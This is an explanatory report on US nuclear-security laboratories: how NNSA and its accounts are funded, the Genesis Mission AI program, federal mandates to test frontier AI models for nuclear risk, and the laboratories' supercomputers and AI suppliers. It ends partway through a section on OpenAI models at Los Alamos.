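# The US nuclear-security laboratories' turn toward artificial intelligence

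## What are the nuclear-security laboratories, and who pays for them?

The US Department of Energy has 17 national laboratories. Three of them, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, design and maintain the country's nuclear warheads. These weapons laboratories answer to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semiautonomous agency that Congress set up inside the department in 2000. NNSA also responds to nuclear emergencies, supplies the reactors that power the Navy's submarines and aircraft carriers, and works to keep nuclear weapons, and the materials and knowledge for making them, from spreading to more countries or to terrorists (nonproliferation).

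Since about 2023, the Department of Energy and its laboratories have put growing amounts of computing, money and expert time into artificial intelligence, especially through the Genesis Mission, a research program that began with an executive order in November 2025. Most of this work uses AI for science, energy and the warhead stockpile, but some of it tests what commercial AI models could teach someone about nuclear weapons. The shift could make AI safer, take people and money away from nonproliferation, or do both, and determining which is partly a matter of federal accounting. The laboratories serve many paying customers with the same specialists and machines, and the rules on who may pay for what are not obvious.

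### The laboratories and their contractors

Los Alamos, founded in 1943, and Livermore, founded in 1952, designed the nuclear explosive part of every US warhead. Sandia is responsible for the parts that arm, fuze and fire the weapon, and for making the complete weapon fit its missile or aircraft. In FY2022 about 11,280 people at Los Alamos, 7,700 at Livermore and 14,140 at Sandia worked on the weapons mission, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2024). The Department of Energy's other 14 national laboratories are mostly civilian. The department's Office of Science, which funds basic physical science from a budget separate from NNSA's, oversees ten of the 17 laboratories, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Energy (DOE) Office of Science* (2024). Two of those ten, Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Pacific Northwest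 in Washington State, also do a good deal of work for NNSA.

Very few people at these laboratories are government employees. At 16 of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories, the government owns the site, and a company or consortium runs the laboratory and employs the staff under a management and operating contract. The exception is the National Energy Technology Laboratory. A Honeywell subsidiary runs Sandia, and the University of California belongs to the consortia that run Los Alamos and Livermore. The model dates from the Manhattan Project. According to the DOE Office of Science's *Management & Operating (M&O) Contracts*, its purpose was to recruit leading scientists and win the war.

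The contracts continued after the war. Gallo (2026) explains why in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, a study of the laboratories' legal category. Contractors are exempt from many federal restrictions on pay and hiring. Their contracts run for up to five years and can be renewed repeatedly (Pacific Northwest has worked under the same one since 1964), so staff come to know the agency's problems well. They also see government and company secrets that an ordinary contractor would not. In exchange, a laboratory must avoid conflicts of interest and may not use its special access to compete with private firms for federal research contracts.

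The other argument is independence. Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia's Government Owned/Contractor Operated heritage* describes contractor scientists as "largely insulated from political pressures." Sandia has an obvious interest in making that claim, and its funding limits how independent it can be. The Departments of Energy, Defense and Homeland Security together covered about 99 percent of its costs in FY2025.

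Congress has worried for decades about whether the laboratories are properly supervised. Gallo recounts that Los Alamos shut down for seven months in 2004, at a cost of $370 million, after staff mishandled classified data and a laser accident partly blinded a student. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, still lists NNSA's major contracts and projects as at high risk of waste and mismanagement. Three think tanks from the left, right and center complained in 2013 of too much supervision, saying that hundreds of department employees were second-guessing routine laboratory decisions. Both complaints may well be right. NNSA has only about 2,000 federal employees, a number that Congress caps, to supervise roughly 60,000 contractor workers.

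### NNSA's four accounts

Congress funds NNSA through four accounts, according to the Department of Energy's *National Nuclear Security Administration Overview*. Weapons Activities took about 80 percent of NNSA's regular FY2026 appropriation of $25.4 billion. It pays for warheads, the factories that make their parts, and the simulation codes and supercomputers that the weapons laboratories use to judge whether old warheads still work. Naval Reactors took 8 percent. Federal Salaries and Expenses, which pays NNSA's own officials, took 2 percent. About 9 percent went to Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation, called "the nonproliferation account" from here on.

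The Washington officials who manage nonproliferation draw their salaries from the Federal Salaries and Expenses account, while the nonproliferation account pays for the laboratory scientists who do the technical work. NNSA could therefore lose a large share of its nonproliferation managers without any change in the nonproliferation account.

The account itself has two main halves. The first consists of the nonproliferation programs proper, and the plans for FY2027 in the Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation*, its budget justification to Congress, give a fair idea of what they do all day. Under Material Management and Minimization, NNSA intends to ship a mobile melting system to Norway and dilute that country's remaining highly enriched uranium, which is usable in a bomb, into a form that is not. Global Material Security is the program for guarding or removing dangerous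 material: its staff plan to eliminate 700 unwanted radioactive sources, 600 of them in the United States, before anyone can put one in a dirty bomb. Nonproliferation and Arms Control supplies tools and technical help to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors verify the peaceful use of nuclear material in 190 countries. The research and development program builds detection sensors, including satellite payloads that watch for nuclear explosions, and pays for seismic work on spotting small underground tests. (A construction project for disposing of surplus plutonium also belongs here, but the department is shutting it down.)

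Counterterrorism and emergency response make up the second half of the account. The best-known part is the Nuclear Emergency Support Team, whose scientists and technicians stand ready to find a stolen or improvised nuclear device and help disable it, or to map contamination after an accident. Another subprogram, Nuclear Threat Science, studies how such devices might work and leads NNSA's assessment of how AI changes weapons threats. The department's FY2027 priorities for this half include keeping nuclear experts who can evaluate frontier AI models at the right level of classification. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

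NNSA funds its testing of AI for nuclear risk from the nonproliferation account, but the testing is not part of the nonproliferation programs. If money moves from uranium removal to AI evaluation, the account's total could stay the same.

### Three ways to pay a laboratory

Congress mostly appropriates money for programs rather than for individual laboratories such as Los Alamos, and the office in charge of each program buys work from whichever laboratories can do it. Global Material Security, for example, works through 11 laboratories. The mix of customers therefore differs a great deal between laboratories, as the table shows for six of them, using figures from the Department of Energy's *Fiscal Year 2025 Report to Congress* (2026). The figures are FY2025 costs, not appropriations, and exclude large construction projects. The last column is separate from the total.

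| Laboratory | Total costs ($ million) | Share from NNSA | Share from Office of Science | Share from Defense Department | Internal research ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | 4,101 | 87% | 3% | 3% | 227 |
| Livermore | 2,986 | 78% | 3% | 11% | 177 |
| Sandia | 4,843 | 63% | 2% | 27% | 265 |
| Oak Ridge | 2,127 | 15% | 50% | 4% | 65 |
| Pacific Northwest | 1,583 | 28% | 18% | 6% | 47 |
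| Argonne | 1,206 | 9% | 59% | 3% | 34 |

The second source of income is work for customers outside the Energy Department, which may be other federal agencies or private companies. This work brought in $4.0 billion of the $23.7 billion that the department's 17 laboratories received in FY2025, or 17 percent. At Sandia the share was 29 percent. A laboratory may take such work from another agency only if the private sector lacks the capability.

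The third source is internal. Each laboratory adds a percentage charge to nearly everything it does and spends the proceeds on research that its own scientists propose, through a program called Laboratory Directed Research and Development. By law, the weapons laboratories must set aside 5 to 7 percent of their national security funding for this, while the general ceiling for the others is 6 percent. The rate at Los Alamos in FY2025 was 5.54 percent, so a $10 million nonproliferation project would have contributed an additional $554,000 or so. Across all 17 laboratories, the charge raised $1.01 billion for 2,648 projects, and the three weapons laboratories accounted for two-thirds of the money.

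The department must approve each project before work starts, but the House Appropriations Committee still objected in its report on the FY2004 bill that laboratory directors could "pool defense and non-defense appropriations at will," something Congress itself cannot easily do. The department addresses this concern with an annual review, in which each laboratory checks that customers' contributions went to research relevant to those customers' missions. The review sorts customers into only three groups, which are defense, non-defense and homeland security. Warhead money and nonproliferation money both count as defense, so a nonproliferation program can legally help pay for an AI project aimed at warheads without the review detecting it.

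### What a budget figure means, and who can change it

A newspaper's figure for "NNSA's budget" could come from any of several stages in the budget process. The president sends Congress a request. The armed services committees write an authorization bill, which sets policy and the amounts that programs may receive but does not provide the money. Congress provides the money through an appropriation, which a different pair of committees writes. "Enacted" figures are appropriations that have become law. NNSA then obligates the money by committing it through contracts, and may not spend it until much later.

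The amounts requested, authorized and appropriated can differ by billions of dollars, as the proposals for FY2027, which began on October 1, 2026, show. The Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026) put the president's request for NNSA at $32.8 billion. By mid-July, the House Armed Services Committee had approved a bill authorizing almost exactly that amount, and its Senate counterpart had approved $32.3 billion. The House Appropriations Committee's bill provided $27.1 billion. None of these bills was law at the time.

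A smaller budget request is weak evidence that a program will do less work, at least for a year or so, because the program may also have money from earlier years or separate laws. Congress appropriates the nonproliferation account "to remain available until expended," so money enacted for FY2026 can pay for work in FY2027. The department says it requested less for Global Material Security in FY2027 because Congress gave the program more than requested in FY2026, and the extra will fund projects the following year. Weapons Activities also has $3.9 billion from a separate 2025 law, which is not included in the annual totals.

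Once Congress has acted, the secretary of energy has limited room to move money around. Under the current statute, reprinted in PolicyRisk's *§6272 Reprogramming* (2026), the secretary must notify Congress before spending more than 115 percent of the amount authorized for a program, or more than $5 million above that amount. The secretary must also notify Congress before spending money on a program that has not been presented to it. For programs authorized at more than about $33 million, the $5 million limit applies first because it is less than 15 percent of the authorized amount.

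Moving money from one authorization to another is harder. Under the rule reprinted in PolicyRisk's *Title 10, Armed Forces*, a transfer may not raise or lower an authorization by more than 5 percent, which is about $118 million for an authorization the size of the FY2026 nonproliferation account. The money must go to a higher-priority item, it may not go to an item that Congress specifically refused to fund, and the secretary must promptly notify the defense committees. The fuller text in FedLexGraph's *Chapter 607* also limits transfers to other national security authorizations, so the secretary cannot use this power to send nonproliferation money to the Office of Science.

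That largely prevents money from moving between accounts in the middle of a year, but an administration can still request less for one program and more for another, and Congress can agree.

### AI safety capacity and crowding out

In this report, AI safety capacity means the people, computing, secure facilities and methods used to find or reduce dangers from AI systems. One example is a weapons physicist who checks whether a chatbot's answers would help someone build a bomb. Using AI for some other good purpose, such as picking out suspicious tremors in seismic data for nonproliferation, does not count. Budget documents put both kinds of work under "AI," so adding them together overstates safety capacity.

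Crowding out is one activity shrinking because another took money, people or machines that it would otherwise have had. One budget line falling while another rises proves little, because the cut may have a different cause. In the FY2027 request, for example, funding for plutonium management falls mainly because a Los Alamos operation moves to the weapons program, which then has to pay for it. Funding for research on nuclear forensics (tracing material or a device to its origin) also falls, which the department attributes to "the prioritization of other DNN R&D program activities." DNN R&D is the nonproliferation research program. The forensics cut is therefore crowding out by the department's own account, but the explanation does not connect it to AI.

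Money is the easiest of the possible losses to trace because it leaves a public record, while staff time is harder. The department concedes that the weapons program and the nuclear fuel industry have shrunk so much since the Cold War that the country no longer has a large group of laboratory staff with hands-on experience of sensitive nuclear work. If one of the few centrifuge specialists spends a month testing a language model, safeguards work loses that month unless somebody hires and trains another specialist, which takes years.

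Several programs can also share the cost of computer time. The nonproliferation research program budgets $3 million a year from FY2025 through FY2027 toward Tuolumne, a supercomputer at Livermore, and weapons research and a Livermore overhead fund cover the rest. More AI work on a shared machine means either longer waits for other users or a larger machine.

A new AI initiative also requires senior officials' time, which has no budget line. NNSA's administrator is already responsible for seven simultaneous warhead programs, and the hours that officials give to AI must be taken from other work. Nobody publishes those hours, so the evidence will always be indirect, such as which posts stay vacant and which decisions are delayed.

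## What is the Genesis Mission, and what came before it?

The Genesis Mission is the Energy Department's program for speeding up scientific research with AI. President Trump created it by executive order on November 24, 2025. The department had proposed something similar in 2024, under President Biden, but Congress never passed the bill that would have authorized it. The two administrations differ most on safety. Much of the AI work the White House wanted from the department in 2023 and 2024 was finding out whether AI models could help someone build a weapon, a task that Trump's order doesn't include.

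### The 2023 order and the testing of AI models

*Executive Order 14110*, which President Biden issued on October 30, 2023, gave the secretary of energy 270 days to plan tools for evaluating AI models, along with testbeds (facilities for rigorous, repeatable testing), and to carry out the plan as far as the department's money allowed. At a minimum, the tools had to show whether a model could produce output that posed a nuclear, nonproliferation, biological, chemical, critical-infrastructure or energy-security threat. They also had to work on models somewhat more capable than those of the day. The order limited the work to guarding against these threats and required the department to develop guardrails to reduce them.

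The order also required other agencies to work with the Energy Department. The Department of Homeland Security had to consult it on whether AI could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and the Commerce Department had to coordinate with it on guidelines for red-teaming, which means testing a system by trying to make it behave harmfully. Although the order promoted AI research and training too, the Energy Department's job under the safety and security section was to deal with risk.

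### FASST, the program that Congress did not pass

The department's own plans focused more on building AI. On July 16, 2024, it announced a roadmap for Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology (FASST). According to the Department of Energy's *DOE Announces Roadmap for New Initiative for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the 17 national laboratories would prepare their scientific data for training AI, build energy-efficient AI supercomputers, and develop models for problems such as battery materials, electricity grids and fusion. FASST was almost entirely about capability. The announcement described the planned models as "trustworthy," but only one sentence covered what FASST would do for safety, which was to offer insight into how large AI systems behave.

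Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski had introduced a bill for FASST that month. The U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024) would have directed the secretary to set up a program to promote AI across the department's missions and, according to Utility Dive, authorized $2.4 billion a year for five years. Manchin's committee sent an amended version to the full Senate on November 21, 2024, and FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), records no action after that. The bill expired with that Congress in January 2025, and FASST ended soon after the Biden administration did.

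Genesis later took over a good deal of the plan, including the AI-ready data, the supercomputers, the scientific models and the partnerships with companies.

### The October 2024 memorandum

Biden gave NNSA his most specific instructions three months after the FASST roadmap, in the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25. It assigned the AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, to lead voluntary unclassified testing of frontier models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and for the ability to act on their own. The Energy Department, acting mainly through NNSA, would test for nuclear risk and could draw on classified weapons information.

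Within 120 days, NNSA was to try to develop a way of testing models quickly and systematically, with automated evaluations, an interface for human red-teamers, and legal and technical arrangements for moving companies' models into government facilities. The department had to complete its first evaluation of a frontier model within 180 days, and no more than 30 days after receiving the model. Evaluators were to test models largely as supplied and, where appropriate, after extra training that might make them more dangerous. A report to the president was due within 270 days and every year after that, covering the evaluators' findings, whether any fixes were needed, and whether the test methods were good enough. Trump took office on January 20, 2025, before any of these deadlines had passed.

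The memorandum also gave the Department of Energy substantial work on building and using AI. When the department planned or renovated computing facilities, it had to consider large-scale AI and, where appropriate, build facilities that could handle frontier models. It also had to start a pilot project on federated AI, which spreads training and data across separate sites. The department's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024) summarized its duties in seven points. Four were about building or using AI (AI facilities, federated AI, faster permits for AI infrastructure, and hiring), two were about testing AI models, and one was about weaknesses in the AI supply chain. Testing AI models for nuclear risks was still by far the department's most detailed assignment.

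On his first day back in office, Trump rescinded Biden's requirement that companies submit their AI safety tests to the government, CIO Dive reported. Three days later, he ordered officials to end Biden's measures regulating advanced models (Klare, 2026, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*). Biden's NSM-25 remained in effect until June 2026.

### What Trump ordered in November 2025

The White House's order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), compares the effort in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. The mission centers on the American Science and Security Platform, a shared system that the secretary of energy must build and run. The platform is to combine the laboratories' supercomputers, commercial cloud computing, the government's scientific datasets, AI models trained for particular sciences, and robotic laboratories.

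The data would train the scientific models. AI agents would then use the models to propose hypotheses and run simulations, and automated laboratories would carry out the most promising experiments and feed the results back. Under one of the department's later plans for NNSA, for example, AI agents would invent and test new methods of purifying plutonium and pass only the best ones to scientists, shortening the process from months to days.

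The order gave the secretary 60 days to propose at least 20 scientific challenges, 90 days to identify available computing resources, 120 days to choose the first data and models and plan how to add more, and 240 days to review the laboratories' robotic facilities. The secretary also had to try to demonstrate a first working version of the platform on at least one challenge within 270 days (by August 21, 2026).

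The mission's best-known goal, to "double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade," comes from the department's launch statement, reprinted in Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025), and does not appear in the order. Neither document defines productivity or gives a starting value, so it is hard to see how anyone could tell in 2035 whether the mission had succeeded. The order does require an annual report to the president on results, "including measurable scientific advances, publications, and prototype technologies." Counting publications would be a poor test of the goal, because AI makes papers easier to write whether or not they contain a discovery.

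### Who runs the mission

Energy Secretary Chris Wright put Darío Gil in charge of the mission. Gil is the department's under secretary for science and a former head of research at IBM. The president's science adviser provides general leadership and coordinates the other participating agencies. According to the American Institute of Physics, Gil told a House subcommittee that every relevant agency had contacted the department to avoid duplicating work.

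The laboratories have organized their contributions into five teams, according to the Department of Energy. Three handle data, infrastructure and models, a fourth applies AI to the scientific challenges, and a fifth manages partnerships with companies and universities. More than 60 organizations are partners, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and xAI. Anthropic was on the list published at the launch, according to Hill Heat's *Review of the Department of Energy Re-organization* (2025), but is missing from the longer list the department published afterwards. The department gives no reason on its page. The Defense Department declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in early 2026, which could explain the omission.

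NNSA fits a little awkwardly into this arrangement. Its administrator, Brandon Williams, is also an under secretary and does not report to Gil. The order does not name NNSA, but it includes "production plants, and national security sites" among the resources the mission will combine. The launch statement is more explicit, promising AI for national security missions, keeping the nuclear stockpile safe and reliable, and developing defense materials faster.

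NNSA acted within a week. On December 1, 2025, it published a request for information titled "Transformational AI Capabilities for National Security," which invited AI developers, cloud companies, universities and think tanks to submit ideas by January 23, 2026. Agencies use such requests to learn what is available before they decide whether to buy anything, so this one committed no money. The topics, as NNSA (2025) listed them, were:

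- developing and using AI on classified systems
- preparing data for training
- building and improving models
- forms of partnership

NNSA's stated aims included faster development of nuclear weapons and better nonproliferation work. It also said it wanted partners to develop "self-improving AI models for advanced physics and engineering." Self-improving AI is one of the developments safety researchers worry about most, and NNSA's announcement did not describe any plan for checking such a model as it changed.

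The mission rests entirely on an executive order, which a later president can revoke. Gil told Axios that the program will last only if Congress appropriates more for research and passes a bipartisan law establishing it. For now, most of the money comes from the department's regular appropriations, according to *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, an analysis by the Washington think tank IFP.

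### The 26 challenges

In February 2026 the Department of Energy published 26 challenges, six more than the order required. *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* devotes about a page to each, describing the problem, how AI might help, and why the department should take it on.

Eighteen of them are civilian. They cover energy (fission, fusion, the electricity grid, underground resources), computing and electronics (quantum machines, chips, data centers), basic physics, biotechnology, critical minerals, water forecasting, the cleanup of old nuclear sites and several other subjects. Some have numerical targets. The department wants AI to help build and license reactors at least twice as fast and to cut their operating costs by more than half. It also wants grid decisions to be 20 to 100 times faster.

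Seven more concern nuclear weapons and national security:

| Challenge | What AI would do | Mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating Nuclear Threat Assessment, Preparedness, and Response | Combine sensor readings, simulations and intelligence for emergency teams | Emergency response |
| Harnessing America's Historic Nuclear Data and Research | Turn eight decades of paper records and photographs into usable data | Weapons |
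| Increasing Experimental Capacity at Nuclear Research Facilities | Schedule and steer experiments at overbooked NNSA facilities | Weapons |
| Integrating Design and Production Operations for Nuclear Deterrence | Connect warhead designers with the plants that make the parts | Weapons |
| Safeguarding Nuclear Materials from Proliferation Threats | Look for signs of proliferation in satellite images and other data | Nonproliferation |
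| Streamlining Production, Removing Red Tape, and Ensuring Safety in the Nuclear Enterprise | Draft safety analyses and work plans for hazardous facilities | Weapons |
| Strengthening Deterrence Through Attribution of Nuclear and Radiological Signatures | Help trace nuclear material to its origin | Forensics |

The remaining challenge, on materials for "strategic deterrence," includes the plutonium plan and also depends on NNSA's facilities and data. That makes eight challenges for NNSA, five of which mainly serve the weapons program. The classification is imperfect because some work serves more than one purpose. The department expects the digitized archive, for instance, to help with treaty verification as well as weapons research. Nuclear weapons were not among the six priority fields that Trump's order specified for the list, but the five weapons challenges make up almost a fifth of it.

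The challenge on red tape deserves more attention. The department argues that current safety processes at high-hazard facilities are slow and fragmented, and that many of the policies behind them no longer suit NNSA's production schedule. It proposes using language models to process the safety requirements, automate safety analyses and continuously produce work plans, cutting planning and documentation time by more than half. Experts would oversee the results, and auditors could check a record of every step. Even so, a model that missed a hazard in a plutonium building could cause harm, and a reviewer under pressure to work twice as fast might not catch the mistake.

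### The first projects

The department invited research teams to apply for funding to work on the challenges. Gil told Axios that it received more than 5,000 proposals, about two and a half times as many as for the next-largest competition in its history. The department selected 278 of them on July 22, 2026.

Universities lead 168 of the 278 projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofit organizations four, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). Although companies lead few projects, 157 of them take part, compared with 142 universities and 16 of the department's 17 laboratories. The largest project is a three-year, $60 million effort to use AI to deliver nuclear facilities faster and run them more cheaply.

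The announcement does not break down the 87 laboratory-led projects by laboratory, so it does not show what Los Alamos or Sandia received. Selection did not guarantee funding, because the department still had to negotiate each award and reserved the right to withdraw.

A second round on October 8 added 12 larger "Phase II" awards and six more of the smaller Phase I awards. The department put the first-year total at 297, although 278 and 18 make 296. By then its press releases had begun to use "Super Intelligence," apparently as a synonym for AI. All 12 of the larger awards came through the Office of Science, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026), and their subjects are typical of that office. The company Commonwealth Fusion Systems will simulate its demonstration fusion device. MIT leads a project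 in fundamental particle physics, and the University of California San Diego will expand a database of RNA structures fivefold. Two civilian laboratories, Fermilab and Lawrence Berkeley, lead work on rugged microchips and on running particle accelerators.

The department announced other benefits for researchers the same day, including $96 million for early-career scientists and a new graduate fellowship (Graham, 2026, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*).

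### Is testing AI for danger one of the mission's purposes?

Judging by the order and the challenge list, the Genesis Mission does not include testing AI models for dangerous capabilities. The order's stated aims are scientific discovery, national security, energy, productivity and a better return on public research spending. The platform's required components include no facility for such testing, and the annual report to the president does not have to cover it. The order's closest provisions are security rules that require the secretary of energy to protect the platform against cyberattack, vet its users, and make outside partners follow classification and export-control requirements. Those rules protect the government's data and computers, but they would not reveal whether a model could teach a user to build a bomb.

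Two of the 26 challenges, on emergency response and on safeguarding nuclear materials, include red-teaming of the mission's own tools. An emergency team needs to know that its software will not misread a radiation sensor, and an analyst needs to know that a suspicious pattern in satellite images is real. This work could produce useful methods for testing AI in general. But even a reliable tool can give dangerous help to the wrong person, which is the problem Biden's 2023 order was meant to address.

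The government could still decide to add safety to the mission. LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI, described the Genesis order as an opportunity to modernize oversight of research that could be used for harm, especially as automated laboratories speed up work in fields like biotechnology. But in the most relevant decision since then, in June 2026, Trump replaced NSM-25 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinded the old memorandum entirely, including NNSA's instructions to test models for nuclear risk. The new memorandum directed the secretary of energy to use the Genesis Mission to develop ways of applying AI to national security.

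The new memorandum calls for testing, mostly of the AI that national security agencies will use themselves. It also directs the Energy Department and others to work with willing companies to protect their most advanced models, mainly from theft and attack, possibly through joint red-team exercises. The public text does not assign nuclear-risk testing to anyone. A classified annex was due within 90 days and may have assigned it.

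A separate executive order that month set up voluntary government reviews of the most powerful models before release. CIO Dive and Klare say it focuses on cybersecurity, and neither mentions a role for the Energy Department.

NNSA can still test AI models without a presidential order to do so. It does this through its counterterrorism programs, whose work does not depend on the Genesis Mission.

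## Whose computers and AI models do the laboratories use?

A laboratory needs a computer on a classified network to use an AI model on classified problems or to test how well it answers questions about them. It usually also needs a company willing to supply the model. NNSA bought most of its supercomputers to simulate nuclear weapons, and it now runs AI on some of them too. The Genesis Mission's large new AI machines are going to civilian laboratories instead. A few companies own the best models, and in 2026 a quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon put the laboratories' access to Anthropic's model, Claude, in doubt.

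### Two groups of machines

NNSA pays for the supercomputers at the weapons laboratories. Argonne, near Chicago, and Oak Ridge report to the Office of Science, and their large machines serve open research.

| Machine | Laboratory | Main purpose | First ran | Classified work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | Livermore | Warhead simulation | 2024 | Yes |
| Tuolumne | Livermore | Unclassified simulation and AI | 2024 | No |
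| Venado | Los Alamos | AI and simulation | 2024 | Since 2025 |
| Mission | Los Alamos | Warhead simulation and AI | Due 2027–28 | Yes |
| Vision | Los Alamos | Open science and AI | Due 2027–28 | No |
| Lux | Oak Ridge | AI for science | 2026 | No |
| Discovery | Oak Ridge | Simulation and AI | Due 2028 | No |
| Equinox | Argonne | AI for science | Planned for 2026 | No |
| Solstice | Argonne | AI for science | Planned | No |

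El Capitan entered the world ranking of supercomputers in first place in November 2024. All three weapons laboratories use it for the warhead simulations that replaced underground tests after 1992. Tuolumne has the same design but is about a tenth of the size. Livermore also runs ordinary clusters for everyday jobs. The newest, Lynx, was in service by June 2026 (Chen, *Cornelis-powered Lynx supercomputer enters service at LLNL, expanding NNSA computing capacity*, 2026).

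Venado opened in April 2024 and was used in its first year for unclassified research, including work on new materials, DNA and the electricity grid. In 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory moved it to a classified network. That had been the plan from the beginning, according to the laboratory's *Venado’s Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (2025).

Los Alamos will get two more supercomputers, Mission and Vision, which Hewlett Packard Enterprise will build around Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. The department first announced them in October 2025, according to *NNSA, HPE, NVIDIA to Build 2 Supercomputers at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (Bennet, 2026). NNSA (2026) expects them to run both simulations and AI agents, and its administrator presented them as part of the Genesis Mission and a way to "accelerate production."

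Lux came online at Oak Ridge in less than a year and became the first supercomputer the Genesis Mission deployed, according to the Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026). It ranked 14th in the world in November 2026. Lux is one of two machines in a $1 billion deal between the department and the chipmaker AMD, Roach reported in *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026). The other is Discovery, the successor to Oak Ridge's current flagship, Frontier. Argonne's Equinox and Solstice will use Nvidia chips.

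The department requested $1.2 billion for FY2027 to support Lux, Equinox and Solstice, according to *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research* (Zhang, 2026). The money would cover running costs, improvements to the laboratories' infrastructure, and some work on quantum computing. It would go to a new Office of AI and Quantum, separate from the Office of Science. The department left the request out of its headline budget total because the money would come from funds that Congress had already appropriated for hydrogen projects under President Biden. The transfer needs Congress's approval and would not take money from nonproliferation.

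### Why simulation and AI need different hardware

A program that simulates a warhead divides it into many small cells and calculates how pressure, temperature and density change in each one over a series of tiny time steps. Each step starts from the results of the last, so rounding errors can build up. Weapons codes therefore rely mostly on 64-bit numbers, which carry about 16 significant digits.

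Training a language model consists mainly of multiplying large tables of numbers and adjusting billions of settings, called parameters, to make the model's predictions slightly more accurate. Each adjustment is a rough estimate from a small sample of the training data, so extra digits add little. Developers do most of this arithmetic with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, which use less memory and let a chip do many more calculations at once. They keep a more precise copy of the parameters because the smallest adjustments would otherwise be lost to rounding.

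The same rounding would ruin many simulations. The common 16-bit format bfloat16 carries only two or three significant digits. Adding 0.001 to 1 in that format gives 1, because the next number it can represent is about 1.008. A simulation that started at 1 and added 0.001 in each of 1,000 steps would finish at 1 instead of 2.

A chip can be much faster with low-precision numbers than with 64-bit ones. The Nvidia Hopper processors in Venado can do at most about 67 trillion 64-bit operations a second, compared with nearly 2,000 trillion 8-bit ones. AI companies are now the chipmakers' largest customers, and some recent designs trade 64-bit speed for low-precision speed. That is awkward for NNSA, which needs both. The world ranking is a poor guide to AI performance because it measures how fast a machine solves equations in 64-bit arithmetic. Lux may be much better at training models than its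 14th place suggests.

Many physics codes spend much of their time fetching scattered pieces of data, so a faster processor helps only if memory can supply the data fast enough. Galen Shipman, who designs advanced systems at Los Alamos, told NNSA that the laboratory's work with Nvidia had focused on memory bandwidth and support for complex applications. Venado has 2,560 superchips that combine a conventional processor with a Hopper processor, and another 920 with only conventional processors, which suit older programs that nobody has rewritten to use Hopper.

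Switching a machine like Venado from simulation to AI can be as simple as running an AI job while the simulation waits in the queue. Running physics simulations on chips made for AI is harder. Scientists can rewrite parts of a simulation to use lower precision and correct the errors afterwards, but they have to show that the new version still gives reliable answers about a weapon they cannot test.

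Moving a machine to a classified network is the most drastic change. It is hard to reverse in practice, because the machine's storage will have held secrets, and it shuts out researchers without security clearances. Venado's move therefore took computing away from open science, though nonproliferation scientists with clearances could in principle still use the machine. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) planned to install another AI machine for basic research in 2026.

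### Who gets the machine time?

The weapons laboratories share their largest machines. Los Alamos's announcement about the Venado supercomputer describes it as a shared resource for NNSA's laboratories and lists some of the work it will do, but does not give each laboratory's share of the computing time. Even a full breakdown by laboratory would not show how much of that time goes to AI, since a Livermore physicist could use an hour to run a warhead simulation or to train an AI model to imitate such a simulation.

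The Office of Science is more open about its rules. A yearly competition called INCITE awards up to 60 percent of the time on its leading supercomputers, such as Frontier, to researchers from universities, companies and laboratories. Time on the new machines may be allocated differently. Under the plan announced with the AMD deal in October 2025, the companies would provide the machines and capital, the department would host the machines, and both sides would share the computing power. The size of the companies' share will determine how much the public gets from the deal.

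NNSA's nonproliferation research program is paying $15 million of Tuolumne's cost. That total includes $6 million from before FY2025 and an FY2027 payment that has only been requested. The funding presumably entitles nonproliferation scientists to use the machine, although their share of the hours may not match the program's share of the cost.

### Dirac, a computer for nonproliferation

The Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2027 Congressional Justification* requests $25 million, all in FY2027, to give the same program its own computer, called Dirac, at Oak Ridge. The request would also pay to upgrade a classified computing system at Oak Ridge that models how gas centrifuges enrich uranium. The document does not explicitly identify Dirac as the upgrade, but the laboratory, year and program all match.

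Such models help analysts work out what a foreign enrichment plant can do and how inspectors might detect its misuse. Good simulations are especially useful now that few hands-on specialists are left. Dirac's stated purpose is physics simulation, so it should not count toward AI safety capacity. But it does show that nonproliferation officials are buying computers for their own work as well as competing with AI projects to use other people's.

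The $25 million purchase of Dirac could still leave less money for other nonproliferation work. The department requested $174.4 million for the Nonproliferation Stewardship Program, the part of the research budget that maintains nonproliferation expertise. That is $12.4 million more than the $162.0 million enacted for FY2026, but the increase covers only about half of Dirac's price. If the full price comes from this program, about $149.4 million would remain for its other work, 8 percent less than the program's entire FY2026 budget. Some of the FY2026 money may also have gone to one-time purchases, so the actual reduction in other work could be smaller.

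### OpenAI, Google and the other suppliers

Los Alamos National Laboratory agreed in January 2025 to install OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer for scientists at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia to share. One of them, o3, was running on the classified machine by late August. The scientists use OpenAI's finished model for their own problems rather than training a competing one.

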